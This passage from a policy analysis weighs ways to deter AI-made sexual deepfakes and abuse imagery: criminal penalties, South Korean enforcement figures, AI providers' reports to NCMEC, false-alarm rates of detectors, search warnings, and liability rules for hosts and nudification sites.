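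Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, sent gun offenders with felony records to federal court, where they faced much longer sentences than under state law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared homicide arrests of adults in Richmond with those of juveniles, and the city's gun homicides with those of cities that had followed similar trends. They found no apparent deterrent effect.

Penalties also jump when a young person reaches the age at which adult courts take over. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18 in individual crime histories from Florida, and found a very small one that was far from statistically significant. Randi Hjalmarsson found in a national survey that young men do notice the change. Their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed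 fewer crimes. Both studies cover people of about the same age as those who make school deepfakes, and they suggest that bringing older teenagers under adult penalties would achieve little.

The threat of jail worked much better in a randomised trial by David Weisburd and colleagues, who tested ways of getting people to pay court-ordered fines. An imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells." The court knew exactly who owed the money, so anyone who did not pay was very likely to go to jail. Nagin also takes the name to show that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows, although it need not be harsh.

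He concludes from the five studies that lengthening short sentences can reduce crime, while lengthening long ones does little or nothing. Policing had more consistent effects. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply. During four periods of high terror alert in Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003, police presence around the National Mall rose by perhaps half, and crime fell.

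Where police go also matters. In Minneapolis, half of all calls to the police came from 3 percent of addresses and intersections. A randomised experiment there roughly doubled patrols at some of the worst places, and total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent compared with places that got no extra patrols. Seven of nine evaluations of similar policies found significant reductions, and little if any crime appeared to have moved to nearby streets.

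Nagin attributes most of this effect to police acting as sentinels, whose presence deters people from offending. He finds much less evidence that police deter crime by catching people afterward. Faster responses to calls did not lead to more arrests, probably because most people call long after the offender has left. He also doubts that better investigations raise the risk of arrest by much.

He refines the old rule that certainty deters more than severity. Almost all the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of being caught, and there is little on whether a higher chance of conviction or prison after an arrest deters anyone. A person can lose his job and his family's respect because of an arrest, whatever a court later decides. Someone with a fixed budget would therefore do better to spend it on catching more offenders than on keeping the same number in prison for longer.

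Later research supports both halves of this conclusion. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin and colleagues, 2022) estimates that each additional officer in American cities prevents about 0.1 homicides a year. It also finds that larger forces make fewer arrests for serious crimes, which fits the idea that officers deter mainly by being seen. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich and colleagues, 2021) combines 116 studies and finds that prison either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it, compared with sentences such as probation.

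### How far street crime resembles anonymous offences

When occupied Denmark was left without police, fraud rose less than robbery, presumably because visible patrols had never done much to prevent fraud. Intimate fakes and online scams resemble fraud in this respect, since someone who makes a fake nude at home doesn't encounter a patrol. The strongest results in Nagin's review, which concern visible policing, therefore apply least to these harms. The closest online counterpart to a patrol is probably a warning message that appears when someone searches for a nudification tool.

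Police mostly investigate online offences after the fact, the kind of work that Nagin finds least effective against offline crime. Digital investigations may do better because chat logs and payment records can last for years, whereas a burglar's neighbours forget what they saw. The arrest of one Korean seller led police to 112 of his customers.

The starting level of risk is also different. People can see when patrols double on a street corner, but they won't notice the chance of conviction rising from 0.4 to 0.8 percent unless someone publicises it, and an offender who ignores small risks would ignore both figures. Publicity about arrests may therefore matter more online than on the street, though the studies in Nagin's review do not test this.

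The evidence from street crime may understate how much arrest deters people without criminal records. Project Exile and the third-strike law targeted people with felony records, who had less left to lose from another arrest and conviction. Students and office workers with no record could lose their reputations and careers, so a visit from the police may deter them more.

The studies that found little effect from harsher sentences also mostly concern increases in sentences that were already long. Many intimate-image laws instead create a penalty where none existed, which is where Nagin expects penalties to have the most effect. His findings are therefore an argument against raising a maximum sentence from five years to ten, but not against making the act a crime.

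### South Korea's heavier penalties

South Korea made both kinds of change at once. In October 2024, according to The Star, it made possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes a crime and stopped requiring proof that people who made them intended to distribute them. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* (2025) gives the maximum sentence under the new law as three years in prison, which is the limit for possession and viewing. Legislators raised the maximum for making or distributing sexual deepfakes from five years to seven. If Nagin is right, the new penalty for viewers should deter more than the two extra years for makers.

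Police believe the changes worked. They infer from a fall in recorded offences that stricter law and an intensive crackdown firmly convinced the public that sexual deepfakes are a serious crime that always leads to punishment (장, 2026, *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*). The figures in the table come from several agencies. NPR and 이데일리 give the police counts for 2023 and 2024, and 김 gives those for 2025 and 2026. The Korea Herald reports the regulator's caseload, and South China Morning Post reports the number of complaints about manipulated images to a government-backed victim support centre. The counts of teenagers come from The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025).

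| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake offences in police figures | 180 | 565 | 1,603 (Jan–Oct) | 1,176 (Jan–Oct) |
| Deepfake videos sent to the media regulator | 7,187 | 23,109 | 15,808 | 17,378 (Jan–Aug) |
| Reports to the victim support centre | 423 | 1,384 | – | – |
| Teenagers accused of deepfake sex crimes | – | 548 | 556 (Jan–Aug) | – |

The police figures nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, the first full year of heavier penalties, then fell by 27 percent between 2025 and 2026. Crediting the law with the fall would leave the earlier rise unexplained. The most likely explanation is that the number of recorded offences depends on much besides how many are committed.

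The law itself broadened the count to include people who only possessed or watched a deepfake. Public attention also affects how many victims come forward. The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* puts reports at 1.85 a day before the crackdown that began on 28 August 2024 and 12.66 a day in the four weeks after it began. That sevenfold rise came before the new penalties took effect and was far too sudden to reflect only new offences. Offences were probably increasing as well, since NPR reports 297 cases in the first seven months of 2024, more than in all of 2023.

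These influences can hide a real change in either direction. If offences fell by a fifth while the share reported to the police doubled, recorded cases would rise by 60 percent. If victims then lost interest in reporting and the share fell back to its original level, recorded cases would halve with no further change in the number of offences.

Even a real fall would not show that heavier penalties caused it, because police were also catching more people. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports that police solved 3,411 online sex crimes of all kinds in the year to October 2025, up from 2,273 the year before. 김 reports that undercover operations rose by about 243 percent to 879 in the following year's crackdown and led to 877 arrests. Part of that increase came from a separate legal change in June 2025, which 장 says allowed undercover work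 in cases with adult victims. ABC News also describes a government plan that combined tougher punishment with stronger regulation of social media platforms.

Police's chance of solving a recorded deepfake case may have risen by more than the penalty did. The arrest rate for fake sexual material was 48 percent in 2023. The Star reports enforcement in 1,462 of 1,827 deepfake-related offences, or 80 percent, under the broader legal definition. That is an increase of about two thirds, compared with two fifths for the maximum sentence for makers, although the two rates are not strictly comparable.

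The regulator's caseload is less encouraging. The Korea Herald's figures work out at about 1,930 videos a month in 2024, 1,320 in 2025 and 2,170 in 2026. The drop in 2025 is consistent with some deterrence, but the number rose again while the penalties were still in force. Copies and foreign videos may account for some of that rise. *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports 3,052 victims aged 19 or younger in 2025, the highest annual number since the national response centre began counting in 2018. However, that total covers every kind of digital sex crime and depends on victims seeking help.

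The ages of suspects provide a rough test that does not depend on totals. Heavier penalties apply in full to adults, less to older teenagers and not at all to younger children. If they had deterred people, offending should have fallen fastest among adults, and the teenage share of suspects should have grown. Instead, the teenage share of deepfake suspects fell from 84 percent in late September 2024 to 62 percent in the year to October 2025 and 59 percent in the latest figures. The broader definition of the offence may explain some of this, because police now also catch people who buy and watch deepfakes, and these people may be older than those who make them. Prevention lessons in schools may also have reduced offending by teenagers.

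Researchers could get closer to an answer by using Lee and McCrary's design. Korean children become criminally liable at 14, so the 2024 law did not change the penalties for 13-year-olds. If offending fell after October 2024 among children just over 14 but not among those just under 14, the heavier penalties would be the most likely cause. Police had caught only 78 children under 14 by late October 2024, so this comparison could probably detect only a large effect.

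## Raising the chance of being caught

Police almost never see someone make a fake, but others often hold evidence of it. The provider of a hosted model has the request, a tool operator has the upload and the payment record, and the victim may have the picture. Any of these can lead to the maker if the holder passes it on and an investigator has time to follow it up.

### What the provider of a hosted model can see

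When someone asks a hosted model to alter a photograph, the provider receives the photograph and the wording of the request. It usually also has the user's email address, and sometimes a phone number or payment card. Storing all this costs little. The greater concern is privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and anything a provider keeps can leak.

Providers mostly respond to misuse by closing accounts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its earlier transparency pages report 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second (Anthropic, 2026). The 11.4 million includes accounts that broke the terms of service or rules about supported regions, so it does not measure the harms discussed here. A ban is a light penalty for anyone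 who can open a new account with another email address.

A report to the authorities is more serious than a ban. American companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to police around the world through its CyberTipline. Anthropic sent 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, about one for every 756 bans. The duty does not cover images of adults, so a provider whose logs show a man using AI to make a nude image of an adult coworker does not have to tell NCMEC.

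OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sends far more reports. It made 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, according to its own *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or picture, so these figures are not counts of offenders.

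Over the same six months of 2026, governments made 794 requests to OpenAI for user data, of which 146 were for the content of conversations and 28 were emergency requests. That is one request for every 159 reports, and some of the requests must have concerned other crimes. Police do not always need to ask, because a report may already name the user and include the image. Still, the ratio suggests that few reports lead to a close look at the account.

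### How many reports police can act on

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. It classed more than 18.8 million as referrals, which usually contain user details, the imagery and a possible location. It classed more than 4.5 million as informational, meaning the company supplied too little information or the picture was viral and many people had already reported it. The two figures add up to more than the total, so referrals could make up 81 to 88 percent of reports. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports as urgent.

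Reports involving generative AI were much less useful. Their number grew from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 figure. The numbers in the table are minimums, so they do not add up exactly.

| AI-linked reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
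| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a written prompt | 30,000 |
| Users putting an abuse file into an AI tool without a written prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 |

Amazon's reports came from scans of the data it uses to train models, and they did not point to an offender or a victim. A later version of NCMEC's page *Generative AI* leaves them out and gives more than 400,000 reports for 2025. Without them, AI-linked reports rose about sixfold in a year instead of twenty-two-fold. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025), released in September, put AI-linked reports at 440,419 for January to June, up from 6,835 a year earlier. Amazon's scans probably explain much of that figure too.

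About 182,000 of the 1.5 million reports (12 percent) concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material, and police could not act on all of them. NCMEC names twelve companies that gave too little information to locate the offence in more than half of their reports, including Amazon AI Services, xAI, Character Technologies (a chatbot companion service) and Invoke AI (image software). An investigator who does not know the country cannot choose which police force to send the case to. But some of the 133,000 reports that leave the role of AI unclear may still identify a user.

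This is one of the easier problems to fix. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in the first months of 2026, after raising the problem. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed making companies' reports more useful for investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* adds that OpenAI wants reports to include users' prompts. A prompt can show what the user meant to make, which an image alone may not.

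Companies also rarely label AI-generated pictures, so police may spend days searching for a child who does not exist. Between 2023 and 2025, companies labelled about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

Most of the 182,000 reports concern people who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool. Software can recognise many such files by their hash, a short code computed from the file. NCMEC's analysts check a picture at least three times before adding its hash to a list of 12.1 million that they share with 78 companies. Hash matching produced 84 percent of Anthropic's reports in the first half of 2026, and a classifier that looks for unknown material produced 13 percent. Providers are therefore best at catching people who already have abuse material. If a boy uploads a classmate's holiday photograph to make a fake, the photograph will not match any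 hash, so a classifier has to catch the fake, and classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching.

### Why most alarms can be false

If a service has 1 million accounts, 100 of which belong to offenders, a detector that catches 95 percent of offenders and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else will flag 95 offenders and about 1,000 innocent users. Only 8.7 percent of the flagged accounts belong to offenders, even though the detector classifies 99.9 percent of all accounts correctly. False alarms outnumber true ones because innocent users outnumber offenders by almost 10,000 to one.

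If the company sent every flag to the police, it would accuse ten innocent people for each offender, and such an accusation can lead to a search of someone's home. Human review can prevent most of these false accusations. If reviewers confirm 95 percent of the true flags and mistakenly confirm 1 percent of the false ones, they report about 90 offenders and 10 innocent people to the police. At ten minutes a flag, the review takes 183 hours, or about two hours for each offender found.

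That is affordable, but it means a stranger reads the private conversations of 1,000 people who did nothing wrong. If the company runs the detector every month and its mistakes fall on different people each time, the detector will flag almost 12,000 innocent users in a year. A stricter setting that caught 70 percent of offenders and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of others would produce 70 true flags and 100 false ones. Each time it ran, the company would miss 25 more offenders but flag 900 fewer innocent people.

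The same detector's flags are much more likely to be right where offenders are common. If 10,000 of the million accounts belonged to offenders, it would flag 9,500 of them and 990 other accounts, so 91 percent of its flags would be right. This favours aiming detection at services built for abuse, or at accounts that have already tried to upload known material, over scanning all of a general chatbot's users with a classifier.

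Anthropic's figures give a partial indication of how often a large provider bans users by mistake. Users appealed 398,000 of its 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. That is about 11 percent of the appealed bans, but only 0.4 percent of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4 percent, because an innocent user may find it easier to switch to a competitor than to appeal. The share could also differ greatly between bans for living in an unsupported country and bans for abuse imagery.

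### Records from operators and reports from victims

A tool operator's customer list avoids much of the base-rate problem, since most people on it paid for what police are investigating. The best precedent comes from attack-for-hire websites, or booters, which knock a chosen target offline by flooding it with traffic. This is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Like nudification tools, booters let customers without technical skill do harm cheaply. They typically keep databases of their users and attacks. Partial logs from Webstresser, the largest booter until police took it down in April 2018, list 412,059 attacks over about four months.

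Getting a service's customer list takes a long investigation, often across several countries. The list has gaps, because customers may have used throwaway addresses or paid in cryptocurrency. Some people on a nudification site's list will have uploaded pictures of themselves. An entry also shows which account made a picture, but not always who was using the account.

A seizure can also produce more names than police can prosecute. Letters and home visits cost far less than trials and could reach many more customers. British police delivered warnings in person to booter users in 2015, in an operation called Vivarium.

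Victims are the other source of leads, and their willingness to report affected the rough estimate of certainty for shared fakes more than any later step did. NCMEC received more than 5,700 reports directly from victims in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. Its removal service, Take It Down (which has the same name as the American law), received more than 130,000 requests that year. The service computes hashes of sexual images taken before the person turned 18 and gives them to participating platforms, which can find and delete copies.

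Young people thus asked for removal about 23 times as often as they reported an offender. Some may not have wanted a prosecution, particularly if the offender was a friend. Take It Down is also anonymous, which makes it easier to use but means police can't learn from a request who made the image. The service could offer a second step in which it reports the image to the police and asks the platform to keep the uploader's account records. That would cost little, and victims who wanted only removal could skip it.

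Children do use such channels to report fakes. *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, describes hundreds of under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves and said someone had faked or manipulated the images. The victim may be able to suggest a suspect. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-made abuse material in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

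### Concentrating enforcement on a few people at a time

All these methods produce more leads than police can pursue, so someone has to choose which to follow. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, argued in *When Brute Force Fails* (2005) that the obvious fair rule, giving every offender the same chance of being caught, can be the worst choice.

Kleiman's example is a car park for shoppers. Each day 1,000 commuters park there illegally to avoid paying $10 elsewhere. A ticket costs $30, but the only attendant can write just 100 a day, so each commuter expects to lose $3 a day and keeps parking there. Kleiman's solution is for the attendant to start at the front. The 100 cars nearest the entrance then get a ticket every day, and their owners start paying to park elsewhere. As the front spaces empty, the attendant reaches cars further back, still writing no more than 100 tickets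 a day, until nobody parks illegally.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people who make fakes, each person gains 2 units from an offence, a conviction carries a sanction of 10 units, and police can bring 10 cases a year. If police spread the cases evenly, everyone faces a 10 percent risk and an expected sanction of 1 unit, which deters nobody. Police could instead tell 25 named people that their cases will come first. Even if all 25 offend, each faces a 40 percent risk and an expected sanction of 4 units, so all 25 have reason to stop.

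Police can then make the same threat to another 25. They must keep watching the first group, but anyone in it who starts again while the others hold back is almost certain to be caught. After the second group stops, the remaining 50 offenders each face a 20 percent risk of being caught, so the expected sanction equals the gain. If one more person stops, the risk for the other 49 rises to 20.4 percent, which gives them all reason to stop even though police haven't named any of them. Police never need to bring a case if everyone believes the threats.

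Kleiman recommends announcing the threat in advance, because each person who believes it leaves police more capacity to deal with the rest. He warns against bluffing, because a threat that police do not carry out makes the next one less credible. Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009) reproduces the abstract of a later paper by Kleiman and Beau Kilmer. The abstract contrasts this "dynamically concentrated" punishment with random or "equal opportunity" enforcement and concludes that concentration can reduce how much punishment is needed.

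The method fails if people cannot tell whether they are in the group. If police announced that they would concentrate on 25 makers without naming them, each of the 100 would have a one in four chance of being in the group and a 40 percent risk of being caught if he was, so his overall risk would still be 10 percent. Police must also be able to tell whether the people they name have stopped. This is easy with parked cars, but Kleiman notes that for offences that are hard to observe, surveillance may cost more than it is worth.

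Existing uses of the idea meet these conditions. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review, describes programmes against gun violence that depend on threatening known people directly and personally. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* proposes warning potential fraudsters, then punishing a few of them quickly and heavily. Insurers know where to send the warning because they have every customer's name and address.

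Police cannot contact an anonymous maker of fakes, but some offenders belong to groups that police can identify, such as the pupils of a school or the customers in a seized database. Police could tell those customers that their names are on file and that any new offence they commit will be given priority. Police could also announce that they will pursue everyone who uses a particular site from now on, and its customers would know that the threat applied to them. However, this works only if police can later get the site's records. Customers can also move to another site, and new nudification sites can open every week.

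### Warnings at the moment of searching

Police can warn people they cannot identify by placing the warning where those people look for an illegal service. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency (NCA), a British police body, bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the United Kingdom searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The NCA used the adverts to warn them that these attacks are illegal.

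Researchers ran decoy servers that attackers unknowingly used, and counted the attacks by the victim's country. This is a reasonable guide to the attacker's country, since many attacks are between people who play online games. In 2017 attacks were rising in both Britain and the United States, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 respectively. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. British attacks stayed level until August and then began to grow again.

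This result is striking for such a cheap measure, but it comes from one campaign in one country, and something else could have held British attacks down in the same months. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) studied seven later campaigns, run in 2021 and 2022 in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Portugal. They compared the change in places that had a campaign with the change over the same period in places that did not (a difference-in-differences design). The results were mixed, and they conclude that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term. Seven campaigns should count for more than one, so a planner should treat search adverts as a cheap measure that may have no effect.

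The British adverts may have worked by correcting what booter users believed about the law. Many thought that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal, so learning that they were crimes may have mattered more than any estimate of the risk of being caught. Some young Korean suspects similarly did not realise that making sexual deepfakes was a serious offence. A warning would achieve less in a country where everyone already knows the law. The wording of a warning also matters. When researchers tested four kinds of anti-DDoS advert, those with a social message drew significantly more clicks than those that threatened, informed or suggested an alternative. However, a click shows only that someone noticed the advert, and that person may still have gone on to attack.

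Police can also put a warning on a site they have seized, where the visitors are former or would-be customers. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used visits to seized booter sites as one measure of a worldwide series of takedowns.

Some evidence also supports warnings about abuse material. Google and Microsoft's Bing showed brief warnings to people who searched for it, and such searches fell by 67 percent over twelve months. The warnings' contribution is unclear because the search engines also blocked results at the same time, and some people may have switched to another search engine. NSCR's *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), from a Dutch crime research institute, cites an experiment that better isolates the effect of the message. Banners with a deterrent message halved visits to a site offering "barely legal" pornography, which presents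 its performers as only just adult. People with a settled sexual interest in children may be harder to deter than visitors to such a site.

Hosted models are a good place to test warnings on AI users, because the provider can log what each person does next. The provider could give half the users whose requests it refuses a plain refusal and the other half a refusal with a warning that the act is a crime, then count how many in each group try again within a month. If 20 percent normally tried again and the warning cut this to 15 percent, a trial with about 900 users in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The provider would not see further attempts by users who switched to another provider's model.

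### Models on private computers

Experts and law enforcement officials told NBC News that offenders already use open-source models to make abuse imagery. If an offender runs such a model at home and doesn't share the images, a warning when he searches for the model is the only one of these methods that might reach him.

Better detection on hosted models also leads some offenders to run models on their own computers instead. Suppose that 100 offenders use a hosted model, and a new detector catches 95 percent of those who stay. If 40 move to their own computers first, the detector catches only 57 of the 100. The 40 who leave are likely to include the most skilled and those with the most to hide.

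## Choosing which intermediaries to hold responsible

An offender who runs a model on his own computer needs little help from anyone, but a nudification site depends on its host and usually on a payment provider. A legislature that cannot reach the site's users or operator can still order those companies to stop serving it. Gatekeeper liability makes an intermediary legally responsible for failing to withhold a service that an offender needs. Kraakman (1986) named this kind of liability in *Gatekeepers* and described the companies as "de facto cops on the beat." His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

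### When a gatekeeper can help

Kraakman regarded punishing offenders directly as the normal way to enforce a law, with gatekeepers as a supplement. He expected them to succeed only under four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that a state could realistically impose deters it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever offenders prefer and whichever other suppliers they could turn to.
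- The law can get gatekeepers to look for it without excessive cost.

Penalties fail most clearly against people who keep their fakes to themselves and against scam organisers in countries that will not arrest them. They may work well enough against a man who posts a fake of his former girlfriend under his own name, so there is less reason to burden an intermediary in his case.

A company might prevent abuse without a legal duty to do so, because users avoid services they find dangerous. American judges and legislators have often relied on this, but *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) explains why it can fail. Abusive users also look at adverts and buy things, and a viral deepfake keeps other people on the site for longer. A company has least reason to act when the victim does not use its service. The woman in the wedding photograph is not a customer of the nudification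 site or its host, so neither risks losing her business.

It is much less certain that gatekeepers can reliably stop nudification. If a host drops a site and it reopens on another host the next day, its customers lose access for only one day. The provider of a hosted model can refuse every request to undress someone, but offenders can turn to open-weight models.

How hard it is to detect misuse depends on what each company can see. A host could use a simple search to find customers whose home pages offer to undress women in photos, but it would struggle to recognise an ordinary photo editor that some people use for the same purpose. A payment provider sees little more than the merchant's name, type of business and sales, so it may miss an operator that registers as a photo editor.

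### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

A common principle in the law of accidents puts liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For a deliberately faked picture, that is the person who makes it. As Spier and Van Loo point out, he can prevent the harm for free by not uploading it, whereas a platform has to pay for software or staff to find it. They still reject holding him alone liable, because he may be anonymous, live abroad or have too little money to pay for the damage.

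Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, use the example of a delivery driver who injures someone. If the victim can identify the driver and he can pay, it matters little whether the law holds him or his employer liable, because the two can divide the cost in his contract. But if he does $50,000 of damage, and he alone is liable but owns only $2,000, he and his employer together risk only $2,000, so they have too little reason to spend on safety. When only the driver is liable, the employer also escapes if witnesses saw the company's name on the van but not the driver's face. Making the employer liable solves both problems.

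Following the economist Steven Shavell, Lichtman and Posner give two reasons for holding someone liable for another person's act. The first is that the liable party may have some control over the other person, as when an employer trains its drivers and checks their work. The second is that liability can reduce the level of a risky activity. Even if a retailer can't make its drivers safer, having to pay for accidents raises its delivery prices, which reduces the number of trips.

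These reasons are not always enough. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring calling patterns, but Lichtman and Posner doubt that the benefit would justify the loss of privacy and the interference with legitimate calls. They are also sceptical of companies that structure themselves to lack control, such as taxi firms that make every cab a separate company. A nudification operator that splits its business among shell companies in several countries deserves the same scepticism.

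In *Mapping AI Policy*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI. They see more value in acting at chokepoints when offenders are anonymous or abroad. Chokepoints are stages of the supply chain where a few companies serve many offenders and are hard to replace. But Curl and Rozenshtein also suggest that responsibility for intentional misuse may belong with the user, because the user chooses what to do with the tool.

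Both views can be right. Threatening the user takes little effort and can prevent harm if he believes the threat, but it won't work if he knows that nobody can find him. Curl and Rozenshtein themselves consider measures against users less useful when offenders are hard to identify. They would also shift liability from an application's operator to its users only for sophisticated misuse that the operator could not reasonably have anticipated, and an operator that advertises undressing can hardly claim that it did not anticipate this use. For AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context, they suggest joint liability along the whole production chain, so that a victim could recover full damages from any company in it.

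For unreachable offenders, Curl and Rozenshtein recommend using chip makers and cloud computing providers as chokepoints. These are suitable for controlling the training of very large models, but not for preventing intimate fakes. An offender can make a fake on a consumer graphics card, and a government could hardly cut off the supply of those cards to offenders without also cutting off people who play computer games. Curl and Rozenshtein also describe the platforms that distribute content as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs, which is more relevant to fakes that people share.

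Scholars disagree about whom the least-cost principle makes responsible for online harms. MacCarthy (2010) reports an argument by Mann and Belzley that intermediaries are the least-cost avoiders because they can find wrongdoers on their own systems, which governments cannot easily do. Rosenzweig (2024), in *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider*, uses the same principle to argue that much of the responsibility for harmful content should lie with parties other than platforms. Resolving the disagreement would require estimates of what each party would have to spend and how much harm that spending would prevent.

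### How strict liability can close a useful service

Suppose a host earns $20 a year from each customer after its other costs, and one customer in 1,000 causes $50,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the host must pay for this harm even if it could not have prevented it. That costs an average of $50 per customer, so the host loses $30 on each one and closes if it cannot raise its price. If its lawful customers each value the service at $500 a year, closing prevents $50,000 of harm for every 1,000 customers but destroys a service worth about $500,000 to them.

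Screening can keep the host in business. If checking customers costs $5 each and prevents 80 percent of the harm, the host's liability falls to $10 per customer and its total cost to $15, leaving a profit of $5. Strict liability then works as intended, because the host spends $5 to prevent $40 of harm without a court telling it how.

The margin is thin, however. If the same screening cost $12, the total would be $22 and the host would close, even though each dollar of screening would prevent more than $3 of harm.

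Closing a service can be the right outcome. If screening were impossible and more than about one customer in 100 caused $50,000 of harm, the harm would exceed the value of the service to everyone else. A service built for abuse may well exceed that rate, but a general web host is probably far below it.

### Other rules for the same host

Legislatures can choose rules that cost the host less. The table shows the host's cost per customer under each rule, assuming it screens where the rule gives it a reason to.

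| Rule | If screening costs $5 | If screening costs $12 | Who chooses the precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $15 | $22, so it closes | The host |
| Negligence | $5 | $12 | A court, after the harm |
| Safe harbour | $5 | $12 | A legislature or regulator, in advance |
| Duty after notice | Cost of handling notices | Cost of handling notices | The host, once someone complains |
| Prohibition | Fees lost from banned customers | Fees lost from banned customers | A legislature |

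Under negligence, the host pays only if it failed to take precautions that a court considers reasonable. Screening that prevents $40 of harm is reasonable at either price, so a host that screens owes nothing for the remaining harm. This keeps the host open but leaves the victims of that harm unable to recover from it. A court also has to find out what screening costs and how well it works, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm.

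In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, Hamdani (2002) warns that courts may contradict one another while technology is changing quickly, and that nervous companies will then check and block more than they should. Precautions that a regulator sets are more predictable but can be out of date by the time a case reaches court. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, favours a duty of care, which is close to a negligence standard, over the near-complete immunity platforms have in the United States.

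A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes certain precautions. The company knows in advance what it has to do, but it has no reason to do better. If someone invented screening that cost $6 and prevented 95 percent of the harm, a strictly liable host would adopt it, because its total cost would fall from $15 to $8.50. A host whose safe harbour required only the older method would spend an extra dollar without reducing its liability.

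Lichtman and Posner distinguish a safe harbour, which protects only companies that take certain precautions, from an immunity, which requires none. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is an immunity that protects American internet companies from most liability for what their users post. For copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created a safe harbour for companies that do not know of an infringement and quickly remove the material once someone notifies them.

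The copyright law effectively imposes a duty after notice, as the Take It Down Act now does for intimate images, and companies have responded on a large scale. Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube took over 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, most of which removed content, and that more than 99 percent were automated and involved film studios and other large copyright holders. These copyright holders can afford to search for copies of their work, but a teenager usually can't afford to search for fakes of herself, and she can't report a fake she has never seen.

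A company that is liable only for what it knows also has a reason not to look for violations. Hamdani would therefore combine a notice rule with a separate duty to monitor. In copyright cases, American courts have partly removed this reason by treating a company as knowing about an infringement if it was aware that it was highly likely and deliberately avoided confirming it.

A prohibition bars companies from serving a whole category of customers. It suits services with almost no lawful use, because mistakes are rare and nobody has to judge individual cases. But a ban on hosting any image editor that could produce a nude would catch a great many ordinary editors. A sensible combination would prohibit serving those built for abuse and apply negligence or a safe harbour to general services, with a duty to act after notice in case a harmful customer gets through.

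### Why companies block too much

A company that fears liability can also stay open but remove anything doubtful. Hamdani's example is a website of photographs, each worth $200 to the site's owner. One in ten infringes copyright and does $1,000 of harm. The site can use either of two filters, each costing $20 per photograph. A careful filter catches half of the infringing photographs and never removes a lawful one. An aggressive filter catches 60 percent but also removes 10 percent of the lawful photographs. The table gives the results per photograph under strict liability.

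| Filter | Net value to an owner who hosts her own site | Cost to an outside host on a fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| Careful | $120 | $70 |
| Aggressive | $110 | $60 |

An owner who hosts her own site chooses the careful filter, because she loses $200 whenever a filter removes a lawful picture. An outside host loses nothing when that happens, so it chooses the aggressive filter.

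Reducing the penalty would not make the outside host choose the careful filter. At any penalty above about $333, it still prefers the aggressive filter, and at any lower penalty it does not filter at all.

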